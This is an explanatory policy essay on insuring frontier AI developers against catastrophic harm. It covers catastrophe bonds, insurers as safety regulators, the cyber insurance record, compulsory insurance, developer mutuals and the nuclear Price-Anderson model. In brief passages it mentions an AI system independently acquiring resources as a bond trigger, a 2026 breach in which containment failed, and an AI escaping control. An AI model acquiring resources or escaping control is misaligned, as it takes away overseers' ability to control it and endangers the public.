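Insurers have long lacked enough money to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and they raise some of it from investors by selling catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. The developer would set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists only to issue the bonds and hold the money investors pay for them. The vehicle would keep that money as collateral in safe assets that it can sell quickly.

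The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If an event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, known as the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, they get their money back at the end of the term. Because the money is already set aside, payment to victims doesn't depend on whether an insurer can pay, up to the amount of the collateral.

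The AI loss that private insurers could carry would be small. A proposal in AI Frontiers assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and demand an additional return of four to six times that because the risk is so uncertain. Together, these make the coupon 10 to 14 percent of the collateral. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by regulation and growing confidence among investors.

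Even a $5 billion bond would provide only a quarter of the cover that Trout thinks ordinary insurers could assemble for a single company. The bond would also be expensive, because developers would pay five to seven times the loss that investors expect to bear. A developer that already holds far more cash than the bond would raise has little reason to pay that much unless a regulator requires it.

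An accident bad enough to trigger AI catastrophe bonds would probably also make AI shares plunge. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida has little to do with the stock market, whereas AI bonds would lose money at the same time as many of their other investments. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. Some hedge funds might be willing to do that, but someone has to take the other side of the bet, and the losses on bonds and shares would still come together.

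The proposal is also meant to make developers act more safely. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would rate each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse ratings would pay a higher coupon. AI Frontiers expects this to make even extinction less likely. However, investors can lose no more than the collateral, just as an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit. If the bonds paid out $500 million in any of the three illustrative accidents, halving the chance of the largest would reduce investors' expected losses by $25,000 a year. An index could still reward developers for reducing the risk of the largest accidents, but its designers would have to insist on that, because bondholders would have little financial reason to.

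Defining what triggers a payout may be the hardest part. One option is to pay when a court awards damages. Courts are fairly good at establishing who caused what, but they are slow, and in the meantime victims would have no compensation and investors would not know what their bonds were worth. A second option is to pay once AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments over which company was to blame, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful, since all of them share the cost of one firm's failure.

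The fastest option is a parametric trigger, which depends on a measurement rather than a judgment. An earthquake bond, for example, can pay based on the magnitude at a given place. AI Frontiers suggests that an AI bond might pay when a system independently gains access to more than a set amount of resources. But a system could cross that threshold without doing harm, or do terrible harm without crossing it. Public agencies measure earthquakes with their own instruments, whereas the best evidence of what an AI system did may be in the logs of its developer, which has a financial stake in what they show. As a compromise, the proposal would move the collateral into escrow when the measured event occurs and pay it out after a court confirms liability. This would secure the money quickly, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

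## Whether insurers make the firms they cover safer

An insurer has little money at stake in a $1 trillion catastrophe but plenty in accidents that fall within its policy limits. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether this leads insurers to make their clients safer. Most of that debate has been about cars, factories and stolen data.

### The case for insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can make the firms they cover safer, and the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published a shorter version of their argument. In their view, insurers often know more than governments about how accidents happen and have better reasons to act on that knowledge. A safety agency inspects only a small sample of firms, and its staff earn no more for preventing accidents. A court sees only the evidence the two sides choose to present. An insurer can study claims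 from many firms, and once it has sold a policy, it saves money by preventing accidents.

Premiums are also more flexible than rules. An agency has to decide whether every building needs sprinklers, while an insurer can offer a discount equal to the losses that sprinklers prevent, and owners who can install them for less than that will do so. Owners may need the insurer's help to judge what a precaution is worth, because few have seen enough fires to know.

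Some precautions mainly protect other people. Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, deters car theft in general, but the buyer pays the full price. An insurer that covers many cars gains from the overall drop in theft, and insurers have often given Lojack owners discounts of 20 percent. For similar reasons, car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

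Workers' compensation is probably the best example of insurers making firms safer. In the 1910s, American states began to make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and they came to require employers to insure against this liability. Insurers charged more to firms with bad accident records and sent engineers to inspect their machinery. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Technology also improved in those years, so insurers didn't necessarily cause the fall. But Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that tying premiums to accident records improved safety, especially at larger firms.

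### Where insurers lack the means or the motive

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022. They accept that insurers try to limit the moral hazard their policies create and that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they doubt that it often reduces harm enough to replace safety regulation or add much to it.

In Trout's summary of their argument, competition is part of the problem. If an insurer spends $5 million working out how to prevent a kind of accident and persuades its clients to take the precautions, a rival that spent nothing can offer those safer clients a lower price. Insurers that want to win customers in a new market may also charge too little for the risk.

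A liability insurer may prefer hiring lawyers to preventing accidents if defeating claims is cheaper. Shauhin Talesh found an example in 2015 among insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims. They mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did much less to help them run a fair workplace.

Research on drivers suggests that insurance can make people either less careful or more careful. In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that drivers take less care once they have insurance. In a more recent American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer, although they were already safer than average. The theory of moral hazard predicts this difference, because the insurer could see how the second group drove.

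### Trout's test

Trout tries to work out when each side is right. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer corrects more distortion than its cover creates, where a distortion is anything that leads a firm to take more or less care than is best for society. If a firm already takes the right amount of care, insurance can't improve on it and may make things worse.

Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition keeps its spending at $40 million. Being insured tempts it to cut that to $30 million. If the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions then add $25 million, the developer spends $55 million, and insurance has made it safer. If they add only $5 million, it spends $35 million and would have been safer without insurance.

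Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would probably gain from the policies he recommends. The company did not pay for his research, but he consulted for it before he joined. While he was a consultant, he wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist.

### Why developers might take too little care

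Trout finds several distortions in frontier AI besides inability to pay, which he doesn't consider the main problem. The first is the race for market share. Competition gives developers a good reason to fix faults that annoy customers. A developer that stopped its models from inventing facts, for instance, would take business from rivals. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, so Trout expects developers to neglect prevention.

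His evidence for this is suggestive. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also points out that OpenAI disbanded its team working on the control of superhuman AI. In a survey he cites, 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be a higher priority, but that doesn't establish how much spending would be best.

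An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them wins the race, so it could hold them all to the same minimum standard. Trout concedes that fair premiums alone would not help. A developer that swaps an expected legal bill for a premium of the same size faces the same choice between safety and speed as before. To change that choice, the insurer would have to insist on safety measures or pay for some itself.

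Trout thinks safety research is also underfunded, because a developer that invents a technique bears the whole cost while its rivals can copy the result. An insurer that covered the whole industry would benefit whenever any client used the technique. But it would have little reason to fund an entirely new way of building AI, because that would not make its clients' existing products safer. If several insurers shared the market, they could copy one another's research, as developers do.

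Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public turned against the whole American nuclear industry. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Trout expects an AI disaster to hurt careful and careless developers alike, which tempts each to rely on the others to be careful. Insurance doesn't automatically solve this problem, since Three Mile Island had liability cover at the time.

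Even developers with good intentions could cause a disaster if each decides alone whether its system is safe to release. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its system safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23 percent.

The last distortion Trout describes is overconfidence. Start-up founders tend to be optimists, and venture capitalists reward them for taking big gambles. The developer that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

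Insurers have more practice thinking about rare disasters. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Their record is mixed, though. They priced nuclear accidents fairly well but did not foresee an attack like the one on September 11, 2001.

### Why bystanders might benefit most

Trout expects insurance to do the most good for large, rare accidents that harm people outside the firm and its customers. Customers who fear a product is dangerous can buy a different one or demand a lower price, which already gives the company a reason to make its product safer, but bystanders can usually only sue. Companies also learn from small accidents that happen every month, while a company that has never had a disaster can easily believe it never will.

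Insurers tend to take large risks more seriously too. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He thinks studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

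Trout counts a rare accident as catastrophic if it costs more than $100 million, so his argument applies to many losses that insurers could pay in full. The argument gives much less reason to expect an insurer to try to prevent harm far above its policy limit.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data breaches, is probably the closest precedent for AI. It is also the sceptics' best evidence. The market grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued. By 2015, a company that suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying victims, according to a study by the Ponemon Institute.

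In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the hope was for insurers to learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could update their policies every year, while a government might take many years to write one regulation. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security.

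Most insurers relied on questionnaires to judge their clients. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. A proper check would have needed technical experts. Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and clients also wanted a quick and unintrusive process, so an insurer that asked for more risked losing business.

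Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security often paid the same as one that did not. CSIS finds that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what clients were doing.

Insurers also learned less from claims than the government had hoped. Companies kept many incidents secret, and hackers changed their methods. After a breach, the lawyers insurers provided sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use the record in court. Without that record, the next breach was harder to prevent.

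In 2019 and 2020, insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that the ransoms insurers paid helped fund more attacks, which increased demand for insurance. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, President Biden signed a law requiring that cyber incidents be reported to the government.

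Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble with AI than with cybersecurity. Companies can hide many AI failures, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. An insurer that could not tell a well-defended computer network from a badly defended one would struggle to judge which of two frontier AI developers was safer. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for frequent, visible accidents, such as driverless car crashes, which insurers can count.

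Insurers might at least enforce basic security measures. In a 2025 IBM study, 97 percent of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application had no access controls for their AI systems. An insurer could make such controls a condition of cover without understanding much about how the model works.

### Whether crude pricing is good enough

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. He cites the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums), which insurers usually want to keep between 40 and 60 percent. In 2017 it was only 32.4 percent for American cyber insurance, although the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic. But the surge in ransomware claims that Schwarcz and Wolff describe began in 2019, so the pandemic can't fully explain the rise.

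NotPetya is also a weaker test than it seems. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, nearly half of the insured total, on its property insurance, so the loss ratio for cyber policies doesn't include that claim.

A loss ratio also measures how well insurers are doing, not how secure their clients are. If attacks doubled and insurers doubled their premiums, the ratio would stay the same. Cyber insurers have kept their losses down partly by excluding catastrophes or setting low limits for them, as Trout acknowledges. Schwarcz and Wolff already accept that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent, so the 2017 figure is weak evidence against their argument.

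Trout has better evidence from recent years. Cyber insurers have begun to scan their clients' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain defences, including multi-factor authentication. This shows that insurers can eventually learn what to ask for and how to check it. Trout does not show that the insurers' clients suffered fewer breaches as a result.

He also argues that crude premiums can limit the amount of risky activity, even if they can't reward care. If a premium rises with the number of people using a developer's models, the developer has a reason to expand more slowly.

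Suppose a careful developer has expected claims of $20 million a year and a careless one of the same size has expected claims of $80 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each $50 million. Either could save $25 million by halving its scale, so the premium discourages activity. But the careful developer pays $30 million too much and the careless one $30 million too little, which could shift business toward the more dangerous company. And if the careless developer spent $10 million to become as safe as its rival, its premium would not fall.

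Insurance would probably also have little effect on how much AI development firms do. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. A $300 million policy would then cost at most $30 million a year. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so the premium would have been about 0.6 percent of that. That premium might make overconfident founders think about a risk they had ignored, but it would hardly slow a race for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars.

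Trout's reply therefore doesn't answer the main objection, because an insurer that can't tell which developer is safer can't charge it less. But Schwarcz and Wolff go too far in saying that insurance almost certainly won't make AI safer. Nobody knows how secure companies would have been without cyber insurers. There are also only a few frontier developers, so an insurer could afford to examine each one far more closely than a cyber insurer examines a typical client. It could hire experts to attack a model and see how it fails, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. But most of the people with the right skills work for the developers.

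The two sides agree that insurers need more information than companies will volunteer. Both welcome California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards. Trout would also make developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault. Insurers would then gain less from paying lawyers to argue that a client had been careful, and relatively more from preventing accidents.

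### Whether the market will grow anyway

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many policies already cover harm caused by AI without mentioning it. Abraham and Sharkey expect AI-specific policies to spread as cyber insurance did, and they put the US cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion. They want courts to consider each kind of harm separately, since insurers may be able to cover injuries and property damage even if they avoid other AI losses.

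Kenneth Abraham also doubted in 2022 that insurers make good regulators. His two positions are compatible, because insurers can sell a great deal of cover without making anyone safer. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld is more cautious about how far the law should go. He argues that the usual case for holding AI companies strictly liable is biased because it overlooks the consequences of expanding liability.

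Cyber insurance supports Abraham and Sharkey's prediction better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes. Many cyber insurers exclude attacks by foreign governments and attacks on critical infrastructure, and the industry has asked the US government several times to cover the worst losses.

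## Proposals to require frontier developers to carry insurance

Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against injuring other people, and a government could likewise require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Without such a law, a developer has little reason to buy this insurance, because much of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

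A developer that bought $2 billion of cover would have higher costs than rivals that bought none, so Trout doubts that developers will buy it unless all of them have to. A law requiring cover would also keep the safest developers in the insurance market. If they could stay out, insurers would be left with the riskiest customers and would have to charge more.

### What happened when Texas made oil drillers insure

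In 2001, Texas passed a law that required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves. Until then, a small driller could pollute a water supply, go bankrupt and leave others to pay for the damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to study the law's effects.

If bankruptcy had been protecting small drillers, the law should have changed their behaviour more than that of large drillers. Boomhower counted violations of water-protection rules in the two years before the law and the two years after it. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the research, violations by small drillers fell noticeably, while those by large drillers showed no meaningful shift. A change in oil prices or in the number of inspectors would probably have affected large drillers too, so neither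 is likely to explain the difference.

Small drillers broke fewer rules partly because they operated more carefully and partly because they drilled less. The ones with the worst records left the industry. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records, and Boomhower finds that firms stopped some expensive drilling that may have done more harm than good.

This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can make firms safer. But insurers could set each driller's premium based on its finances and accident history, and no frontier developer has a history of catastrophes. The law also had little effect on large drillers, which could already pay for the damage they caused. If AI followed the same pattern, a mandate would have the least effect on the richest developers.

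Drillers still have some ways to avoid paying their bills. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American firms often transfer oil and gas wells, and that wells earning little money are especially likely to go to firms with low revenues. The new owners produce about as much from the wells but are less likely to plug them afterwards. An AI developer might similarly transfer an old model to a poorer company that the insurance mandate didn't cover.

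Texas requires drillers to post bonds, which are financial guarantees, before they start work. The size of a bond depends on how many wells the company has. After 31 oil companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year of the pandemic, a campaigner quoted in the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* said taxpayers would still have to pay for plugging wells. Compulsory insurance for AI developers can likewise leave the public to pay most of the cost of a catastrophe if the required coverage is too low.

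### Requiring assets instead of insurance

Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This would keep out the firms with the least to lose, which take the least care. It would also keep out some poor firms whose work is worth the risk, so *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm a firm could cause. An asset minimum would not make the firms that meet it more careful.

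Compulsory insurance can encourage care if insurers can see how careful their clients are and charge careful clients less. Shavell proves that in this case the best insurance requirement is better for society than the best minimum asset requirement.

When insurers can't observe how careful a firm is, compulsory insurance can make firms less careful, even firms that an accident would bankrupt anyway. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets might cause $100 million of harm, and spending $2.49 million on precautions would cut the chance from 15 percent to 10 percent. Without insurance, the precautions would save the firm $2.5 million in expected losses, barely enough to justify them. Now suppose the law requires the firm's insurance cover and remaining assets to add up to $100 million. The premium would be about $9 million, leaving the firm with about $41 million to lose. The precautions would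 then save it only about $2.1 million, less than they cost, so the firm wouldn't take them, and the expected harm would rise from $10 million to $15 million.

Shavell chose these numbers so that a small difference would change the decision. The example proves that compulsory insurance can backfire, but it doesn't show how often it does. For a rich AI developer, the effect would be tiny because the premium would be a very small fraction of its assets.

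Shavell also found that a mandate tends to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers and understand the risk, because they will pay less for a dangerous product anyway. This favours limiting a mandate to harm done to outsiders. He further found that premiums won't keep out a worthwhile business if firms can borrow against their expected profits.

Most of the laws Shavell examined let a firm count its own assets toward the required amount. Under such a law, Anthropic, which has raised almost $250 billion in cash, could meet a $2 billion requirement without buying any insurance. This is fine in Shavell's model, because a firm that can pay for the harm it causes already has the right incentives. Trout would forbid developers from counting their own assets, because he thinks competition and overconfidence lead even rich developers to take too little care, and he wants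 an outsider to have a say in what they do.

### Trout's two mandates

Trout describes a mandate that he expects to fail and one that he thinks could work.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | A wide variety, including small and frequent product accidents | Specific catastrophes |
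| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can write in many | Insurers can't exclude named threats, such as failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons |
| Who can provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with high ratings for financial strength, and no captive that insures only its parent |

Trout expects several insurers to offer the broad mandate's policies. Most would be in the "excess and surplus" market, which specialises in risks that ordinary insurers avoid. Uncertainty would raise premiums, though competition for a new group of customers would push them down. An insurer with many clients and modest coverage limits could wait for claims and learn from them, and would have little reason to study each developer closely.

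The broad mandate would also make insurers decide what their existing policies cover. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), two researchers at the think tank RAND reported in September 2026 that most insurers had not taken a position on AI losses. Trout predicts that a broad mandate would lead many insurers to exclude AI from ordinary policies and sell that cover separately. Businesses would then at least know whether they were covered for AI losses.

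The largest developers would probably use captives. Trout objects that a captive does what its parent wants. An ordinary insurer with a poor financial rating would lose customers, but a captive has only one customer, which may be happy with the extra risk. Other insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. If the law required them to cover catastrophes up to a limit of $100 million, they might do little to study the risk. Somebody in the industry told Trout that at best an insurer would set up a working group, and at worst it would give the job to someone already too busy.

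The narrow mandate would give an insurer a few very large policies, each worth studying in detail. Trout expects insurers to model how a catastrophe could happen, since they would have no past claims to rely on and couldn't risk waiting for any. He also proposes that the law require them to search regularly for threats nobody has considered.

That cover would be hard to find. A few insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of it. Trout estimates that it would cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. He expects that developers would find no seller for cover much above $500 million. If an insurer offered $2 billion at the same rate, the developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. That premium would be fair only if the policy paid out in full every 10 to 17 years on average. Much of the price is therefore probably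 a charge for not knowing the risk.

Even $2 billion is small compared with the largest developers' own money. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar accident, it would lead a firm with $250 billion to spend only about $800,000 more on care each year. The case for the narrow mandate therefore depends on the insurer's inspections and conditions. Trout mainly hopes the mandate would create an institution whose only job was to study and prevent AI catastrophes.

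A mandate also depends on the liability the policy covers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed that only the developer should be liable for a catastrophe, regardless of fault and up to a cap. He argued that a cap does little harm if it is well above what developers could pay, and that raising it much above $200 billion would probably not make them more careful. But Anthropic could now have more than $200 billion in cash, so a cap at that level might protect it from damages it could afford.

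*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private liability insurance, with an industry pool absorbing frequent smaller losses and the federal government reinsuring the largest. Trout instead wants the industry's own institution to concentrate on catastrophes, because customers already push developers to fix everyday faults.

### If no insurer will sell enough

If the law required $2 billion of cover and no insurer sold it, frontier development would have to stop. Trout doesn't want that, and suggests two ways to create an insurer that would provide the cover.

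One option is a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that the ordinary market won't take. Regulators can require insurers to join. Five policies of $2 billion each would put at most $10 billion at risk, less than 1 percent of the surplus of American property and casualty insurers. The industry could afford that loss, even if no single insurer wants to insure a risk it can't price.

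The other option is a mutual owned by the developers. Trout thinks a mutual would charge less because it would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from its members, easing the shortage of experts outside the laboratories. He recommends that governments encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to impose an association, with its higher premiums, if they don't.

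Either would probably be the only seller of this cover. A monopoly would have some advantages, since developers couldn't look for a more lenient insurer and no competitor could copy its safety research. But a mutual would start with its members' own money, so it would add little to what victims could collect unless reinsurers also contributed.

### Whether rivals would police one another

In September 2026, Trout, Dattani and Kvist made a fuller case for a mutual. Dattani and Kvist are founders of the AI insurance company Trout works for. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) argues that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so experts never investigate what went wrong. The proposed mutual would enforce safety standards, and its members would review one another's incidents and pool their research.

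Suppose five developers own a mutual in equal shares, and one of them causes a $2 billion accident. Each loses $400 million. The prospect of that loss gives the other four a reason to monitor the fifth. But the fifth has less reason to be careful than if it had to pay the whole $2 billion, unless the mutual charges riskier members more. Pressure from its rivals can make up for this only if they can see what it is doing and have the power to stop it.

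A mutual, owned by the developers it insures, could raise a careless member's premium, require changes or expel it. If the law required cover and no other insurer offered it, an expelled developer would have to stop its frontier work. This would give its competitors a great deal of power, and they might expel a promising newcomer for undercutting their prices while claiming that it was dangerous. Government review of premiums and expulsions would reduce this risk, but the reviewers would need to understand the technical arguments.

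Members might also be too lenient with each other, since a developer that criticises a rival this year may face that rival's inspectors next year. Trout points out that courts applying negligence law often judge a firm by the usual practice of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its payouts by keeping standards low. Such an insurer would want every developer to meet the usual standard but might oppose research that would raise it. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability, under which following industry practice is no defence.

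Mutual insurers in other industries offer some encouraging precedents. According to Trout and colleagues, the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete fiercely. Nuclear operators' own mutual requires its members to join an inspection body. That body once passed ignored warnings to a company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of two of the company's senior executives. The inspectors' threat was effective partly because a public regulator backed it.

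Leading AI developers are already building a way to govern themselves that doesn't include insurance. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the plan had become a national structure for self-government by October. A standards body could do much of the reviewing that Dattani wants from a mutual, but it wouldn't have to pay for an accident that its standards failed to prevent.

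### Weil's case for insurers as inspectors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes a similar complaint about independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check whether a developer met the government's safety goals. Supporters hope that competition between these organisations would produce better and more current standards than a government agency could write.

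Under the leading proposals, developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the banks whose securities they rated. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The government could revoke lenient verifiers' licences, but to do so it would need the technical expertise that private verification was supposed to make unnecessary.

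Weil proposes that insurers check whether developers are safe. They could hire the same experts as a regulator but, unlike a regulator, would lose money if they approved a dangerous developer and it caused an accident. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay claims, neither of which would require it to judge AI models. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever the company made a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's weights for anyone to download.

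Weil relies on competition to make insurers price accurately. This is convincing for accidents that happen often enough to produce claims, because an insurer that charges too little for them soon finds out. But developers would choose and pay their insurers, and an insurer that undercharged for a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster could win customers for decades before anyone noticed. For rare catastrophes, the stronger position seems to be Trout's, which favours a single specialised insurer partly to stop insurers from competing to be the most lenient.

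Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer would have no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones. He also wants the government to keep monitoring the risks not reflected in premiums.

The duty to disclose would let regulators and outside researchers see which dangers an insurer had ignored. Liability for false assessments would be harder to apply. If an insurer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01 percent and one happens the next year, the estimate may still have been reasonable. A court could more easily punish an insurer that claimed to have run a test it had never run. The court would have to act before a catastrophe, because the insurer might be bankrupt afterwards.

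Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as preventing model theft and monitoring AI agents, reduce the risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, a breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, revealed that safeguards had been weakened and containment had failed. Weil expects the worst accidents to involve the same failures. This is plausible if an AI system escapes control, but less so if somebody uses a model to design a virus.

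### What lawmakers have done

None of the American measures that Weil discusses would require frontier developers to buy insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, comes closest to his plan. It followed the Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, mentions among that June's proposals.

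The FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. It would not require developers to carry insurance. Weil thinks Congress could amend the bill to link an insurance requirement to the audits, since the bill already includes licensed verifiers and federal oversight. The amendment would still have to settle every point on which Trout's two mandates differ, including the coverage limit, the exclusions and whether captive insurers qualify.

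States have also concentrated on verification:

- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed.
- Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it.
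- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require developers to carry liability insurance. The European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in 2020, but the European Commission left it out of its 2022 draft directive on AI liability and withdrew the draft in 2025. Britain has no general AI statute that could contain such a requirement.

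### Objections to a mandate

Sceptics doubt that insurers can price cover for an AI catastrophe. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell it, and that they insured satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had much of a track record. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests that insurers estimate losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as they do for terrorist attacks. Trout finds that insurers have done fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure, and badly with dangers they hadn't thought of. Roughly priced premiums would still fund inspections, but they would be a poor guide to which developer was safer.

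A mandate could also give insurers a veto over AI development. Weil welcomes this up to a point, arguing that a developer that can't afford the premium for what it wants to do should probably do something else. That makes sense if the insurer has examined the developer and found it dangerous, but less sense if insurers have simply decided to avoid the whole industry. A joint underwriting association would solve that problem, but if it had to insure every developer, it couldn't refuse reckless ones. Lawmakers would have to let it turn a developer away for stated safety reasons, probably with a right of appeal to a public body.

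Small firms would find the premiums much harder to pay. Cover of $2 billion would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or between 2 and 3.3 percent of the value of a company worth $6 billion, as Mistral was when Trout wrote. Trout would apply the mandate only to frontier developers, and suggests that smaller ones could carry cover in proportion to their activity. That would keep premiums affordable, but a firm's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. Some of the firms that a mandate drives out may be the most dangerous ones, as the Texas drillers showed.

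Trout thinks fears that insurers with a large stake in AI would lobby to limit developers' liability are exaggerated. He cites a study of changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of the insurance lobby's influence. He takes more seriously the danger that governments would rely on insurers and never develop their own expertise, but argues that private standards can lead to public ones, as when insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

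ARI, an American advocacy group, would give the government a larger role. Its plan allows for accredited private verifiers, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would also report to the government every quarter on how far they had automated AI research. An insurance mandate would probably work better alongside such a system, because insurers could use what the government learned. Government inspectors would also have reason to look for the catastrophes that cost an insurer almost nothing.

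## The nuclear model: layered cover under the Price-Anderson Act

Every commercial nuclear plant in the United States carries private liability insurance. The owners of all the large reactors must also contribute money after a bad accident at any of them, even a competitor's, and a federal regulator inspects reactors and decides who may run them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the insurance arrangements, and several proposals for AI borrow from it.

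### Why companies would not build reactors without the Act

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, but a lack of insurance held them back. A major accident seemed unlikely but could have led to claims far larger than any insurer would cover. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out unless the law limited what they could owe, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A General Electric executive was among the witnesses in 1957.

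Insurers also had doubts, because in the 1950s there were hardly any reactors and no past claims to base premiums on. In 1956 insurers formed a pool in which each took a share of every policy. The pool offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million.

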